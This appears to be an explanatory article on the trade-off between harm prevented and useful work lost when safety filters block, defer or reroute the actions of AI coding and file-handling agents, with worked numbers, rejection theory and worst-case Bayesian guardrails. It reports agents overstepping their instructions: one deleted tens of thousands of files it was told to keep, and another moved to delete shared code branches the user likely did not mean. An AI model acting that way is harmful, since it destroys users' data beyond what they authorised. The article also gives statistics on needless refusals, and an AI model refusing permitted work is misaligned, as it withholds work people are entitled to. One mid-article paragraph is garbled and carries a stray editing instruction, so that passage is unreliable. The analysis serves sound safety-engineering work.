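# The usefulness cost of abstention-based safety filters for capable AI agents

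## What a safety filter that abstains does, and how its cost is measured

A safety filter assesses a request to an AI system, or an action the system proposes, and can stop it before it takes effect. Many such filters now guard AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to run commands, edit records, send messages and delete files. When the filter estimates that the risk of harm is too high, it abstains, and the request or action does not go ahead as proposed. Abstention prevents some harm, but it also stops, delays or degrades some acceptable work. The value lost in this way is the filter's usefulness cost. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) trace the idea of abstention to the 1970s, when researchers first let a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) reject ambiguous cases and pass them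 to a better model or a human expert.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to clean up old files in the company's cloud storage. The agent lists the files, picks those nobody has opened for two years, and issues a delete command. A filter could screen the employee's request before the agent starts. It could screen what the agent reads, since a file or web page may contain planted instructions. Or it could check each command just before it runs, when the exact target is known.

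Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a mode that checks commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the user's rules decide some actions immediately, reading files and editing inside the working folder mostly need no review, and nearly everything else goes to a second model that can block it. That model's default block list includes mass deletion on cloud storage and age-based deletion from shared scratch folders, so it would probably block the cleanup. The employee could lift the block by naming the action and its exact target.

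Whether the block is a mistake depends on facts missing from the request. AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning*, a help page for Amazon's storage service, explains that with versioning on, an ordinary delete only adds a marker and the owner can restore the file, but deleting a specific stored version is permanent. The same cleanup can therefore be harmless in one storage folder and cause permanent data loss in another. It can also be unclear what the user has permitted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project. The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

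### Four ways to abstain

A refusal withholds one answer or action and leaves the rest of the task intact. In a chat, the user loses the answer, but with an agent the loss is often smaller. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason. According to Anthropic, a mistaken block then results in a single retry, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. If there is no other way to do the cleanup, the old files stay where they are or the employee deletes them by hand.

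*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) defines quitting as an extra action the agent can choose, which immediately ends the whole task. The agent therefore does the filter's job itself. The user loses every remaining step, including steps that nobody doubted, and may be left with a half-finished job in which some of the old files are gone and there is no list of which ones.

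Fallback sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how this works for Fable models. When a check flags a request in certain areas of cybersecurity, biology or AI development, a model from the weaker Opus line answers instead, and the answer is labeled with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so Opus also answers later questions that no check would have flagged. The user gets an answer quickly but loses whatever the stronger model would have added.

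Deferral hands the decision to a person or another expert. The cleanup waits until the employee or a storage administrator has looked at the list. If the reviewer approves, the work still gets done, but later, and it takes some of the reviewer's attention. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue that filters with only two labels, safe and unsafe, confuse deferral with refusal. In their scheme, a filter should refuse actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, and ask about actions that would be fine if the user meant them. Real systems mix the outcomes. Claude Code refuses first, then goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

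### A thousand actions

In an example with invented numbers, agents across the company propose 1,000 actions in a week. The filter estimates each action's probability of harm and stops those above its harm threshold of 10%. An audit later establishes which actions were harmful.

| | Went ahead | Stopped by the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 931 | 49 | 980 |
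| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the filter lets through, is 4 in 20, or 20%. The false-block rate, the share of acceptable actions that the filter stops, is 49 in 980, or 5%. Many sources, including Anthropic, call these error rates the false-negative and false-positive rates.

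Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts, here 93.5%. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard definitions. Let g equal 1 when the system acts and 0 when it abstains, and let ℓ be the loss from acting. Coverage is then the average of g over all cases, and selective risk is the average of ℓ × g, divided by coverage. If a harmful action counts as a loss of 1 and an acceptable one as 0, the selective risk from the table is 0.004 / 0.935, or about 0.43%, compared with 2% without a filter. This result depends heavily on how the loss is defined. If one of the four missed actions wiped a customer database, counting it as 1 would greatly understate the harm done that week.

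A filter is well calibrated if its estimated probabilities match how often harm occurs. Of the 65 stopped actions, 16 were harmful, about 25%. If the filter's estimates for those 65 also averaged 25%, they match the record. If they averaged 60%, they were too high, and a threshold labelled "10%" stops some actions whose true risk is well below that. A filter can rank actions correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that a coherent ranking is enough for choosing which cases to reject, but a company with only a ranking has to set its threshold by trial on cases whose outcome it knows. Unfamiliar actions make this harder, because good estimates on past cases are weak evidence about new kinds of case. Lenders and colleagues therefore separate ambiguity rejection, which declines cases where mistakes are likely, from novelty rejection, which declines cases unlike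 the training data.

The filter wrongly stops only one acceptable action in twenty, yet 49 of its 65 stops, about three-quarters, are mistakes because the base rate is low and acceptable actions far outnumber unacceptable ones. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% of stops would be mistakes. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) covers the same problem in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small site with about 100,000 events a day and at most two real intrusions. One false alarm per thousand events produces about 100 false alarms a day, so even if a detector caught every intrusion, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson expected the security officer to stop caring about alarms well before they became that unreliable.

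The refusal rate, 6.5% in the table, is the easiest number to collect, but on its own it measures neither safety nor cost. It would be the same for a filter that stopped 65 acceptable actions and no harmful ones as for a filter that stopped all 20 harmful actions and 45 acceptable ones. The rate also changes when users start asking for riskier things, even if the filter stays the same.

At least two numbers are necessary, one for each direction of error. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026)

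(That last paragraph came out garbled, with a title repeated mid-sentence. Delete it and use this one in its place.)

Measuring a filter's errors takes at least two numbers, one for each direction of error. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often a model abstains on queries that require abstention and how often it abstains on queries it could have answered. For deferral, Chen and colleagues report an over-ask rate, the share of actions fit to run that the filter sends to a person, and an under-ask rate, the share of actions worth asking about that it runs without asking. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) criticizes tests that count only needless refusals, because they don't measure missed harm. It also points out that some graders for web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card.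 *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should not. An agent earns credit only if it gets both right, so always acting and always refusing each score 0%.

### What the cost consists of

Even a false-block rate only counts mistakes, and the same 49 mistakes can waste very little work or a great deal. If the agent recovers from each with a 30-second retry, the week's loss is about 25 minutes of machine time, but if each ends a task that would have saved someone an afternoon, the company loses 49 afternoons. This lost work is the most visible part of the usefulness cost.

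Delay is a separate matter because deferred work may still get done. A reviewer who checks the queue once an hour delays each action by half an hour on average, which matters little for a storage cleanup but a great deal for a repair to a failing server. Degraded answers are harder to detect. After a fallback, the user has an answer and may never learn what the stronger model would have produced, so a count of unanswered requests doesn't capture the loss in quality.

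Reviewers spend time on correct stops as well as mistaken ones. At three minutes each, the 65 stops in the table take three and a quarter hours. A specific question, such as "Versioning is off; delete these 412 files permanently?", takes less time to answer well than "May I proceed?" Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the agent to pause and name exactly what is missing, whether a detail of the request, a fact it could not confirm, or an approval. Chen and colleagues warn that needless questions also train users to approve important alerts without checking them.

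Safety filters also add computing costs. Each separate check in Claude Code sends part of the session's record and the pending action to a second model, which adds a round trip before the action runs. On some plans, these checks count towards the customer's usage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a plan to stop charging for them, which would shift the cost to Anthropic. Anthropic also bills users for some requests to its Fable models that a filter blocks before any answer appears, including those blocked by its biology filter.

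### Why agents differ from question-answering models

Most of these measures come from systems that answer one question at a time. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention in that setting as the refusal to provide an answer. An agent makes many decisions within one task, and the errors accumulate. At the table's false-block rate of 5%, if errors are independent, the chance that all 20 actions in a harmless task pass is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Nearly two-thirds of such tasks would hit at least one mistaken block. That is a nuisance if each block requires only one retry, but if a block ends the task, most of these tasks would fail.

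An agent's actions can also have irreversible side effects. Liu and colleagues give the example of a travel agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and only then abstains by reporting that it cannot do the job, when the traveller has already lost the original flight. A filter can cause the same harm by stopping the agent partway, for example by allowing the cancellation and then blocking payment for the new seat.

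Some risks are not visible in the initial request. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), a Ukrainian news report, retells the account of a developer who had Claude Code rebuild a test copy of some working files and told it to leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the originals. During cleanup the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were due for deletion. A filter that judged only the instruction would have classified it as an ordinary, careful request. For this reason, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian hold that the theory of single predictions does not transfer directly to agents, because a decision at a late step has to account for unverified assumptions from earlier steps and actions already taken.

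A company worried by such cases might lower its threshold from 10% to 1%. Suppose the filter in the table then stops 19 of the 20 harmful actions and 196 of the 980 acceptable ones. At the old threshold, it stopped about three acceptable actions for each harmful one. Lowering the threshold stops another 49 acceptable actions for each of the three additional harmful ones caught, and the reviewers' queue grows from 65 actions to 215. How much acceptable work does a strict threshold block for the harm it prevents? Can human reviewers keep up when agents act often, in unfamiliar settings, where a single error does serious damage?

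## The theory of when to refuse

The theory of rejection assigns a loss to abstaining and compares it with the expected loss from going ahead. Stopping 147 more acceptable actions to catch three more harmful ones is worthwhile if each harmful action would have destroyed a customer database, but not if each would have wasted ten minutes of someone's time.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow studied the problem in 1957 for systems that recognize characters, and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state his rule for any kind of loss. Let x be everything the system can observe about a case, and let r(x) be the expected loss if it gives its best answer. Let ε be the fixed loss from abstaining. The system chooses a function c(x), which equals 1 when it acts and 0 when it abstains.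 Its expected loss is then the average, over all cases, of

c(x) × r(x) + (1 − c(x)) × ε.

The choice in one case doesn't affect the loss in any other, so the system can minimize the total loss by minimizing this expression separately for each x. The expression equals r(x) if the system acts and ε if it abstains, so the best policy is to act when r(x) is below ε and abstain when r(x) is above ε. When the two are equal, both choices are equally good.

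If every wrong answer costs 1 and every right answer costs nothing, r(x) is the probability of being wrong. With ε at 0.2, a classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this doesn't require a full probability estimate. The classifier has to determine whether its answer is more than 80% likely to be right, but not whether the figure is 88% or 96%. A safety filter likewise needs precise risk estimates only near its threshold, but a strict filter may have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 5,000 from a risk of 1 in 20,000.

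### A threshold for actions

For an agent's action, let p be the probability of harm, L the loss if harm occurs and B the value lost by blocking. Running the action has an expected loss of p × L, and blocking it loses B. By Chow's rule, the filter should let the action run only if p × L is less than B, or

p < B / L.

If blocking an action loses $10 worth of work (B) and the harm would cost $100,000 (L), blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds B / L, or 1 in 10,000. This formula counts B as lost even when the blocked action would have been harmful. If harmful actions produce no useful work, the exact threshold is B / (B + L), or 1 in 10,001. The difference matters only when L is not much larger than B.

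The formula also gives how much worse a harm must be than a block to justify a given threshold. A 10% threshold is justified if a harm is about ten times as bad as a block, and a 1% threshold if it is about a hundred times as bad. The company blocked 49 acceptable actions for each additional harm it caught, so the change was worthwhile if a harm is more than 49 times as bad as a block. That ratio is an average, and it was higher among the last actions stopped. If the filter is well calibrated, the actions right at a 1% threshold include 99 acceptable ones for each harmful one, and those at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 include 9,999. A strict filter therefore blocks a lot of acceptable work even when all its estimates are right. At the 1 in 10,000 threshold, that is a mistake unless a harm really is about 10,000 times as bad as a block.

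B depends on what happens after the block. If the agent only has to make a ten-cent retry, the threshold in the example falls to 1 in a million. If the block ends a task worth $200, the threshold rises to 1 in 500. A company that makes it easier to recover from a block therefore lowers B, which justifies a stricter filter. When the filter defers to busy reviewers, B also includes the cost of their time, which rises as the queue grows.

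L is usually the harder number to estimate. Franc and colleagues note that the rule is awkward to apply when the losses come in different units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of quantifying the loss from disengaging a car's autopilot. A tenfold error in L changes the threshold tenfold. Errors in p also matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. A company could similarly use separate thresholds for deletions and outgoing mail if its filter overestimates risk in one and underestimates it in the other. Some filters instead replace p with the highest plausible estimate.

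### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose the company wants evidence that a group of actions really does carry a risk below 1 in 10,000. It lets n of them run and sees no harm. If the true rate of harm is b and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − b)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for b gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

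b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is the zero-error case of the binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use. To bring b down to 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 harm-free trials. At 1,000 actions a week, that takes 30 weeks, and someone must check every outcome. One harm raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A threshold of 1 in a million would require three million harm-free trials, or about 58 years at the same pace.

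Even a successful trial bounds only the group's average rate of harm. Suppose that one action in a thousand is of a kind that causes harm once in 200 uses, and the rest are harmless. The average is then 1 in 200,000, and the group has about an 86% chance of passing the trial, although the dangerous kind causes harm at 50 times the threshold rate. A company with a very strict threshold will rarely have a long enough record for each kind of action, so it has to rely on the filter's estimates or on knowledge of how the action works, such as knowing that a versioned storage folder keeps deleted files.

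### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The storage example gives a few points on the curve.

| Harm threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.00% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.43% |
| 1% | 78.5% | 0.13% |

Giving up the first 6.5 percentage points of coverage reduces selective risk by about 1.6 points, but giving up the next 15 reduces it by only 0.3. A filter that ranks actions well stops the most dangerous ones first, so each further reduction in risk requires giving up more coverage than the last.

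Franc and colleagues compare three ways of choosing a point on the curve. In Chow's cost-based form, the user sets the cost of abstaining. In the bounded-risk form, the user sets a maximum selective risk and the system finds the highest coverage within that limit. In the bounded-coverage form, the user sets a minimum coverage and the system finds the lowest risk. They prove that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to act when r(x) is below a threshold and choose at random when it is exactly at the threshold. A company that can't put a dollar figure on harm can therefore set a target for risk or coverage and still get a threshold rule.

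The target and the threshold are different numbers, however. In the table, a 10% threshold gives a selective risk of 0.43%, because most of the actions that pass are far safer than the threshold requires. A company that wants average harm below 1% and sets its threshold at 1% will block much more than it needs to. In the bounded-risk form, the threshold also depends on the mix of actions. If agents start performing thousands of harmless file reads, the average risk falls, and the rule can accept riskier deletions without missing its target. In the cost-based form, the threshold doesn't change, because reading more files doesn't affect the cost of losing a database.

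Another weakness of a risk target on its own is that a system can meet it by never acting. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) examines this problem for systems that sort security alerts by type of attack. Many guarantees limit the share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong. That share equals the action rate multiplied by the error rate among the actions taken, so it is zero for a system that never acts. A system that acts on 1% of cases and is wrong every time also meets a 1% limit. Li noticed the problem when a classifier in one training run met its target by handling no alerts, although 20 further runs did not confirm the failure. Li therefore also requires a minimum action rate. With a risk limit of 5% and an action rate of at least 50%, at most a tenth of the actions taken can be wrong, and the system must handle at least 45%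 of all cases correctly.

Li also shows that a system can appear safer by reporting its answers in broader categories, so that some errors count as correct. A safety filter could appear safer in the same way if its evaluators counted every file deletion as the same outcome, whether or not the owner could restore the files.

### What data can guarantee

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked whether a system can be certain of making no errors and still act on a guaranteed share of cases. They assumed noise-free data, where some rule in a known set of candidates labels every case correctly. Their strategy keeps each candidate that fits all m training examples and acts only where the remaining candidates agree. The correct rule is always among the remaining candidates, so a unanimous answer is always right. With a finite set of candidates,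 the share of cases the system rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and no other error-free strategy can act on a larger share. The guarantee weakens as the number of candidates grows, so a large set requires far more examples.

With infinitely many candidates, the guarantee can disappear. Suppose every case is a point on a circle and each candidate rule is a straight line with acceptable cases on one side and harmful cases on the other. However many acceptable points the system has seen, a line can separate any new point from all of them. The candidates that fit the data therefore disagree about every new case, and a system allowed no risk must reject them all. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that linear rules can force this outcome, but they also show that coverage recovers for better-behaved data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

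Data is noise-free only if what the filter sees always determines whether an action is harmful. A filter that sees a delete command but not the versioning setting fails this condition. Wiener and El-Yaniv later addressed noisy data in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. They aimed to match the best candidate rule on the cases the system accepts, which is a weaker guarantee because that rule may itself make errors.

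Geifman and El-Yaniv allow a small selective risk and guarantee, with a chosen probability, that it stays below a calculated limit. Their method starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score and a labeled sample of size m. It uses binary search to try about log₂ m confidence thresholds, and calculates an upper limit on the error rate for each from the binomial distribution. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, using a classifier that was right 93.5% of the time. At 99.9% confidence, coverage fell from 96.0% with a 5% error target to 84.7% with a 2% target and 78.6% with a 1% target.

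Searching for a threshold also requires more data, because each one tried is another chance for an unsafe threshold to pass by luck. To account for this, the method divides the permitted failure probability by the number of thresholds. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, this raises the number of clean actions required from 30,000 to about 58,000.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) avoids much of this problem by treating each threshold as a hypothesis that the risk is too high and keeping only the thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis. If the company fixes the order of testing in advance, for example from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure, the method needs no correction for multiple attempts. The requirement then returns to about 30,000 clean actions among those the filter accepts. The method can also control several risks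 together, so a company could set limits on both harm and false blocks. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, so the company knows it has either too little data or a filter that cannot meet those limits.

Both methods assume that the calibration cases and the later cases are independent draws from the same distribution. An agent's consecutive actions are not independent, so 30,000 actions from 150 long sessions contain less evidence than 30,000 from separate sessions. Attackers who learn what the filter accepts will deliberately change the distribution, and new kinds of input can void the guarantee even without an attacker.

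### A better threshold or a better filter

Changing the threshold moves the filter along its risk-coverage curve, so it gains safety only by giving up coverage. A better estimator or more information moves the curve itself, so the filter can block less of the acceptable work at the same level of risk.

In the storage example, 98% of actions are acceptable, so a filter that ranked them perfectly could stop all the harm at 98% coverage. The company's filter blocks 21.5% of actions at its strict setting and still lets one harmful action through. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, divide such a shortfall into five parts:

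- noise that no classifier could remove, because the inputs don't determine the outcome
- a model too weak to learn the best rule
- errors in ranking cases by risk
- chance variation in a limited sample
- imperfect training, and differences between training data and real use

Better calibration does little to close the gap. If a correction raises or lowers the estimates without changing their order, the filter accepts the same actions at any given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three image classifiers. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the ranking. Their theory covers only losses of 0 or 1. A filter whose possible harms range from a lost draft to a lost database should rank actions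 by expected loss, and the theory doesn't give the size of the gap in that case.

Calibration still matters for a company that derives its threshold from costs, since Chow's rule compares actual probabilities, but it isn't enough. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) note in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that an estimator that gives every case the overall average is perfectly calibrated. In the storage example, such an estimator would assign every action a 2% risk, so a 10% threshold would block nothing and a 1% threshold would block everything.

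More information can reduce errors that recalibration cannot. A filter that is given only "delete 412 files" cannot distinguish a recoverable deletion from a permanent one, whatever its threshold. If it first checks the versioning setting, it can allow the recoverable deletion and block the permanent one. The noise that Rabanser and Papernot call irreducible is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs.

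*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen et al., 2026) measures the value of information that arrives while a language model is working. A small added network reads the model's internal state as it writes a solution and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. The model stops once that chance falls below the value of the fallback, which is Chow's rule applied at every step. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Phi-3 answered 16% correctly without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of attempts, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for baseline methods at the same coverage. The method therefore achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage. In mathematics, however, waiting for more information uses only computing time, whereas an agent that waits until step 15 may already have deleted the files.

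The evidence for filters on agents is harder to classify. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to check each tool action before it runs. The training data pair safe and unsafe continuations of the same earlier steps, to isolate the risky decision from its context. They also include harmless tasks that use similar tools, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous. On two tests of agents under attack, the filter reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3%, while task performance fell by 2.8 points. Compared with a standard training method, StepGuard's method raised task performance by up to 6.7 points and the attack success rate by only 0.3 points.

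That looks like a better curve, though some of the change could be movement along the old one. The method gives more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model currently judges less accurately, and this can act like a change of threshold. Attacks also rose slightly, as they could if the threshold had shifted. Testing both versions across a range of thresholds would show whether the curve itself improved.

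### Rare harm and the price of a block

Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable ones. Out of 10,000 actions, the filter blocks an average of 0.9 harmful ones and 99.99 acceptable ones, or about 111 acceptable actions for every harmful one.

Test results can hide this. Zheng and colleagues built artificial examples partly because unsafe actions are rare in real use. On a test set in which half the actions are harmful, 99% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. That percentage cannot carry over to real use, although catch rates and false-block rates can if the actions are similar.

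The filter can still be worth using at a ratio of 111 to 1. If each block costs $10 and each harm costs $100,000, it prevents $90,000 of expected harm for every 10,000 actions and loses about $1,000 of work. The next table shows how its value changes with the cost of a block at the same error rates.

| What a mistaken block costs | Work lost per 10,000 actions | Smallest harm for which the filter pays |
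|---|---|---|
| A retry, $0.10 | $10 | $11 |
| One piece of work, $10 | $1,000 | $1,111 |
| A whole task, $200 | $20,000 | about $22,200 |

A filter is worth running against almost any real damage if the agent only has to retry after each block, but only against serious harm if each block ends the task.

### Long tasks

Even a false-block rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the storage filter's 5%, causes trouble over a long task. If errors are independent from one action to the next, a task with 200 acceptable actions has a 63% chance of at least one false block, since 0.995 to the power of 200 is about 0.37. The average is one false block per task whether or not the errors are independent. If they cluster because the filter misjudges one kind of command every time, fewer tasks have false blocks, but those tasks have many.

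Suppose the task is worth $200. If each false block costs a ten-cent retry, the average loss is ten cents per task. If the first false block ends the task and all its value is lost, the average loss at the same error rate is about $127, more than a thousand times as much.

Most systems fall somewhere in between. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer's screen, the filter briefly explains each block and the agent proposes another action from the same state. The task fails if the filter approves none of the agent's proposals within a fixed number of retries. A filter that misjudges one command will often misjudge a similar one, which makes retries less effective. With three attempts per step and a 0.5% false-block rate, independent errors would almost never end a task. If each retry after a false block instead has a 50% chance of being wrongly blocked, each step has a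 0.125% chance of ending the task, and about 22% of 200-action tasks fail.

Retries also help harmful actions get past the filter. If the filter misses 10% of harmful proposals and a misled agent tries three independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 27%. Limiting retries or checking later attempts more strictly improves safety but loses some of the usefulness that retries add.

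*AgentGuard* (2026) gives an example of needless refusals rising by more than task completion fell. It compares the coding agent Claude Code with and without a filter on 100 tasks that contain adversarial steps. With the filter, correct handling of those steps rose from 25.0% to 62.7%. Needless refusals rose from zero to 19.3%, but completion of harmless work fell only from 49% to 42%. This is probably because the agent finished some of the refused work another way and would have failed to complete some of the rest even without the filter.

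The risk of harm also accumulates over a long task. Keeping the chance of harm at each step below 0.04% keeps the chance of any harm over 25 steps below 1%, because the chance of at least one harm never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. The limit is almost the same if the steps are independent, since 0.9996 to the power of 25 is about 0.99. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 7,500 clean trials to support this limit. For a task of 200 steps, the limit falls to 0.005% and the number of trials rises to about 60,000. Longer tasks thus reduce usefulness because the filter has to be stricter at each step and has more steps at which to block something acceptable.

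An equal limit for every step is wasteful, though. Suppose 24 of the 25 steps are file reads with almost no risk and one is a valuable repair with a 0.5% chance of harm. The whole task stays within the 1% budget, yet a limit of 0.04% per step blocks the repair. A filter that tracks the total risk could allow the repair if its risk estimates are accurate enough to be summed.

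## Filters that assume the worst plausible case

Chow's rule compares a single probability of harm with a threshold, but the same record of past actions can support several probabilities. If an agent has deleted files for a year without complaint, the company's backups may be working, or nobody may have needed to restore a file yet. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter that keeps every explanation the evidence leaves plausible and blocks an action if the probability of harm under any of them exceeds a threshold C.

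The paper calls each explanation a theory. A theory gives the probability of every possible observation, such as the outcome of each action in each situation. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which expresses how believable it is before any data arrive. After each observation, the filter multiplies every theory's weight by the probability it gave that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The results are the posterior weights.

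The paper treats harm as a yes-or-no event, and each theory assigns a probability of harm to each proposed action. Developers don't have to write a rule that defines harm, but they do need data that carry information about it, and the paper leaves collecting that data to future work. A company that wanted to treat a lost draft more leniently than a lost database would have to define two harm events, each with its own threshold.

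### Three theories about one deletion

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a batch of files, and three theories remain after a year of data.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backups work | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Some backups are out of date | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| The backups have silently failed | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0120 |

The last column adds up to about 0.017, which is the average probability of harm. Most of it comes from the theory with only 2% of the weight.

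A filter that assumes the worst plausible case needs a rule for which theories count as plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from heaviest to lightest and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory stays in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The working-backups theory always stays. The outdated-backups theory drops out once α exceeds 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, and the failed-backups theory drops out once α exceeds 0.02. At α = 0.05, only the failed-backups theory is excluded, and the worst plausible probability of harm is 0.05. At α = 0.01, all three theories stay, and it is 0.6.

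The paper also describes a filter that needs no α. It finds the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, then uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. Here the failed-backups theory has the largest product, so the estimate is again 0.6.

| Filter | Estimate | C = 0.02 | C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 0.017 | allows | allows |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.05 | 0.05 | blocks | allows |
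| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.01 | 0.6 | blocks | blocks |
| Theory with the largest product | 0.6 | blocks | blocks |

A threshold of 0.1 would suit a company that loses $10 of work when an action is blocked and $100 when an action causes harm. Running the deletion then has an expected loss of $1.69. The filter with α = 0.01 blocks the deletion, so if the weights are right, the company loses $8.31 more on average than it would by running it. But if the backups have failed, the averaging filter has approved an action with a 60% chance of harm.

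The paper explains the choice with a committee of wise people who hold equally plausible theories, one of which is true. A majority vote goes wrong whenever the member with the true theory is in the minority. If the committee always adopts its most pessimistic member's forecast of harm, it never underestimates the harm.

### What the two bounds assume

Proposition 3.3 covers the filter that picks the largest product. It assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories form a finite or countable list without duplicates, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero. Under these conditions the true theory's weight approaches 1, so after enough observations it stays above every other theory's weight. From then on, the filter's estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

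To prove this, let w* and h* be the true theory's weight and probability of harm, and let w and h be those of the chosen theory. The chosen theory has the largest product of weight and probability of harm, so w × h is at least w* × h*. The true theory has the largest weight, so w* × h is at least w × h. Therefore w* × h is at least w* × h*, and dividing by w* gives that h is at least h*.

The proposition doesn't give the number of observations this takes, so a company can't tell whether it has enough. Until it does, the estimate can be far too low. If the failed-backups theory were true but had a weight of only 0.001, its product would be 0.0006. The filter would choose the outdated-backups theory and estimate a 5% risk when the true risk was 60%.

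An agent's observations aren't independent either. Proposition 4.5 drops that assumption and covers the filter with α. The user chooses an acceptable probability of failure, δ. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step, however long the agent runs. The worst estimate in the set is then never below the true probability of harm.

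The argument uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight. Suppose the true theory gives some observation a probability of p, and the weighted average of all the theories gives it m. When that observation occurs, the true theory's weight is multiplied by p/m, so its reciprocal is multiplied by m/p. This happens with probability p, so it contributes p × m/p, or m, to the average factor. The values of m for all possible observations add up to 1, so the reciprocal doesn't grow on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price from which no buyer can expect to profit. The chance that such a price ever rises twentyfold is at most 1 in 20.

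If δ = 0.05 and the true theory has a prior weight of 0.001, the reciprocal of its weight starts at 1,000 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20,000. The weight therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying above 1/20,000, or 0.00005, and the guarantee requires α to be below that value. The paper shows by example that no higher floor holds in general.

### The price of the guarantee

At α = 0.00005, a theory with one twenty-thousandth of the weight can block an action. Enough harmless trials will remove such a theory, but a lower α requires more of them. Suppose the three theories differ only in how often they expect the deletion to cause harm, and every trial deletion is harmless. The next table shows how many trials it takes for each theory to drop out.

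| | α = 0.01 | α = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed backups | 1 | 7 |
| Outdated backups | 44 | 149 |

With C = 0.02, the filter that meets the guarantee would allow the deletion only after 149 harmless trials. It would block every attempt until then, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a test of the backups or a record of deletions by employees. The largest-product filter would need only 30 trials, but its guarantee assumes independent data and starts at an unknown time.

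The guarantee also depends on the true theory being among the candidates. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on an online forum, argues that nobody can check this independently, because confirming that the candidates include an accurate theory of everything relevant to harm would require solving much of the problem the filter was meant to solve. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weights settle on the theories closest to it. The bound can still fail in that case, because a theory can fit nearly all the data and be wrong about a rare disaster.

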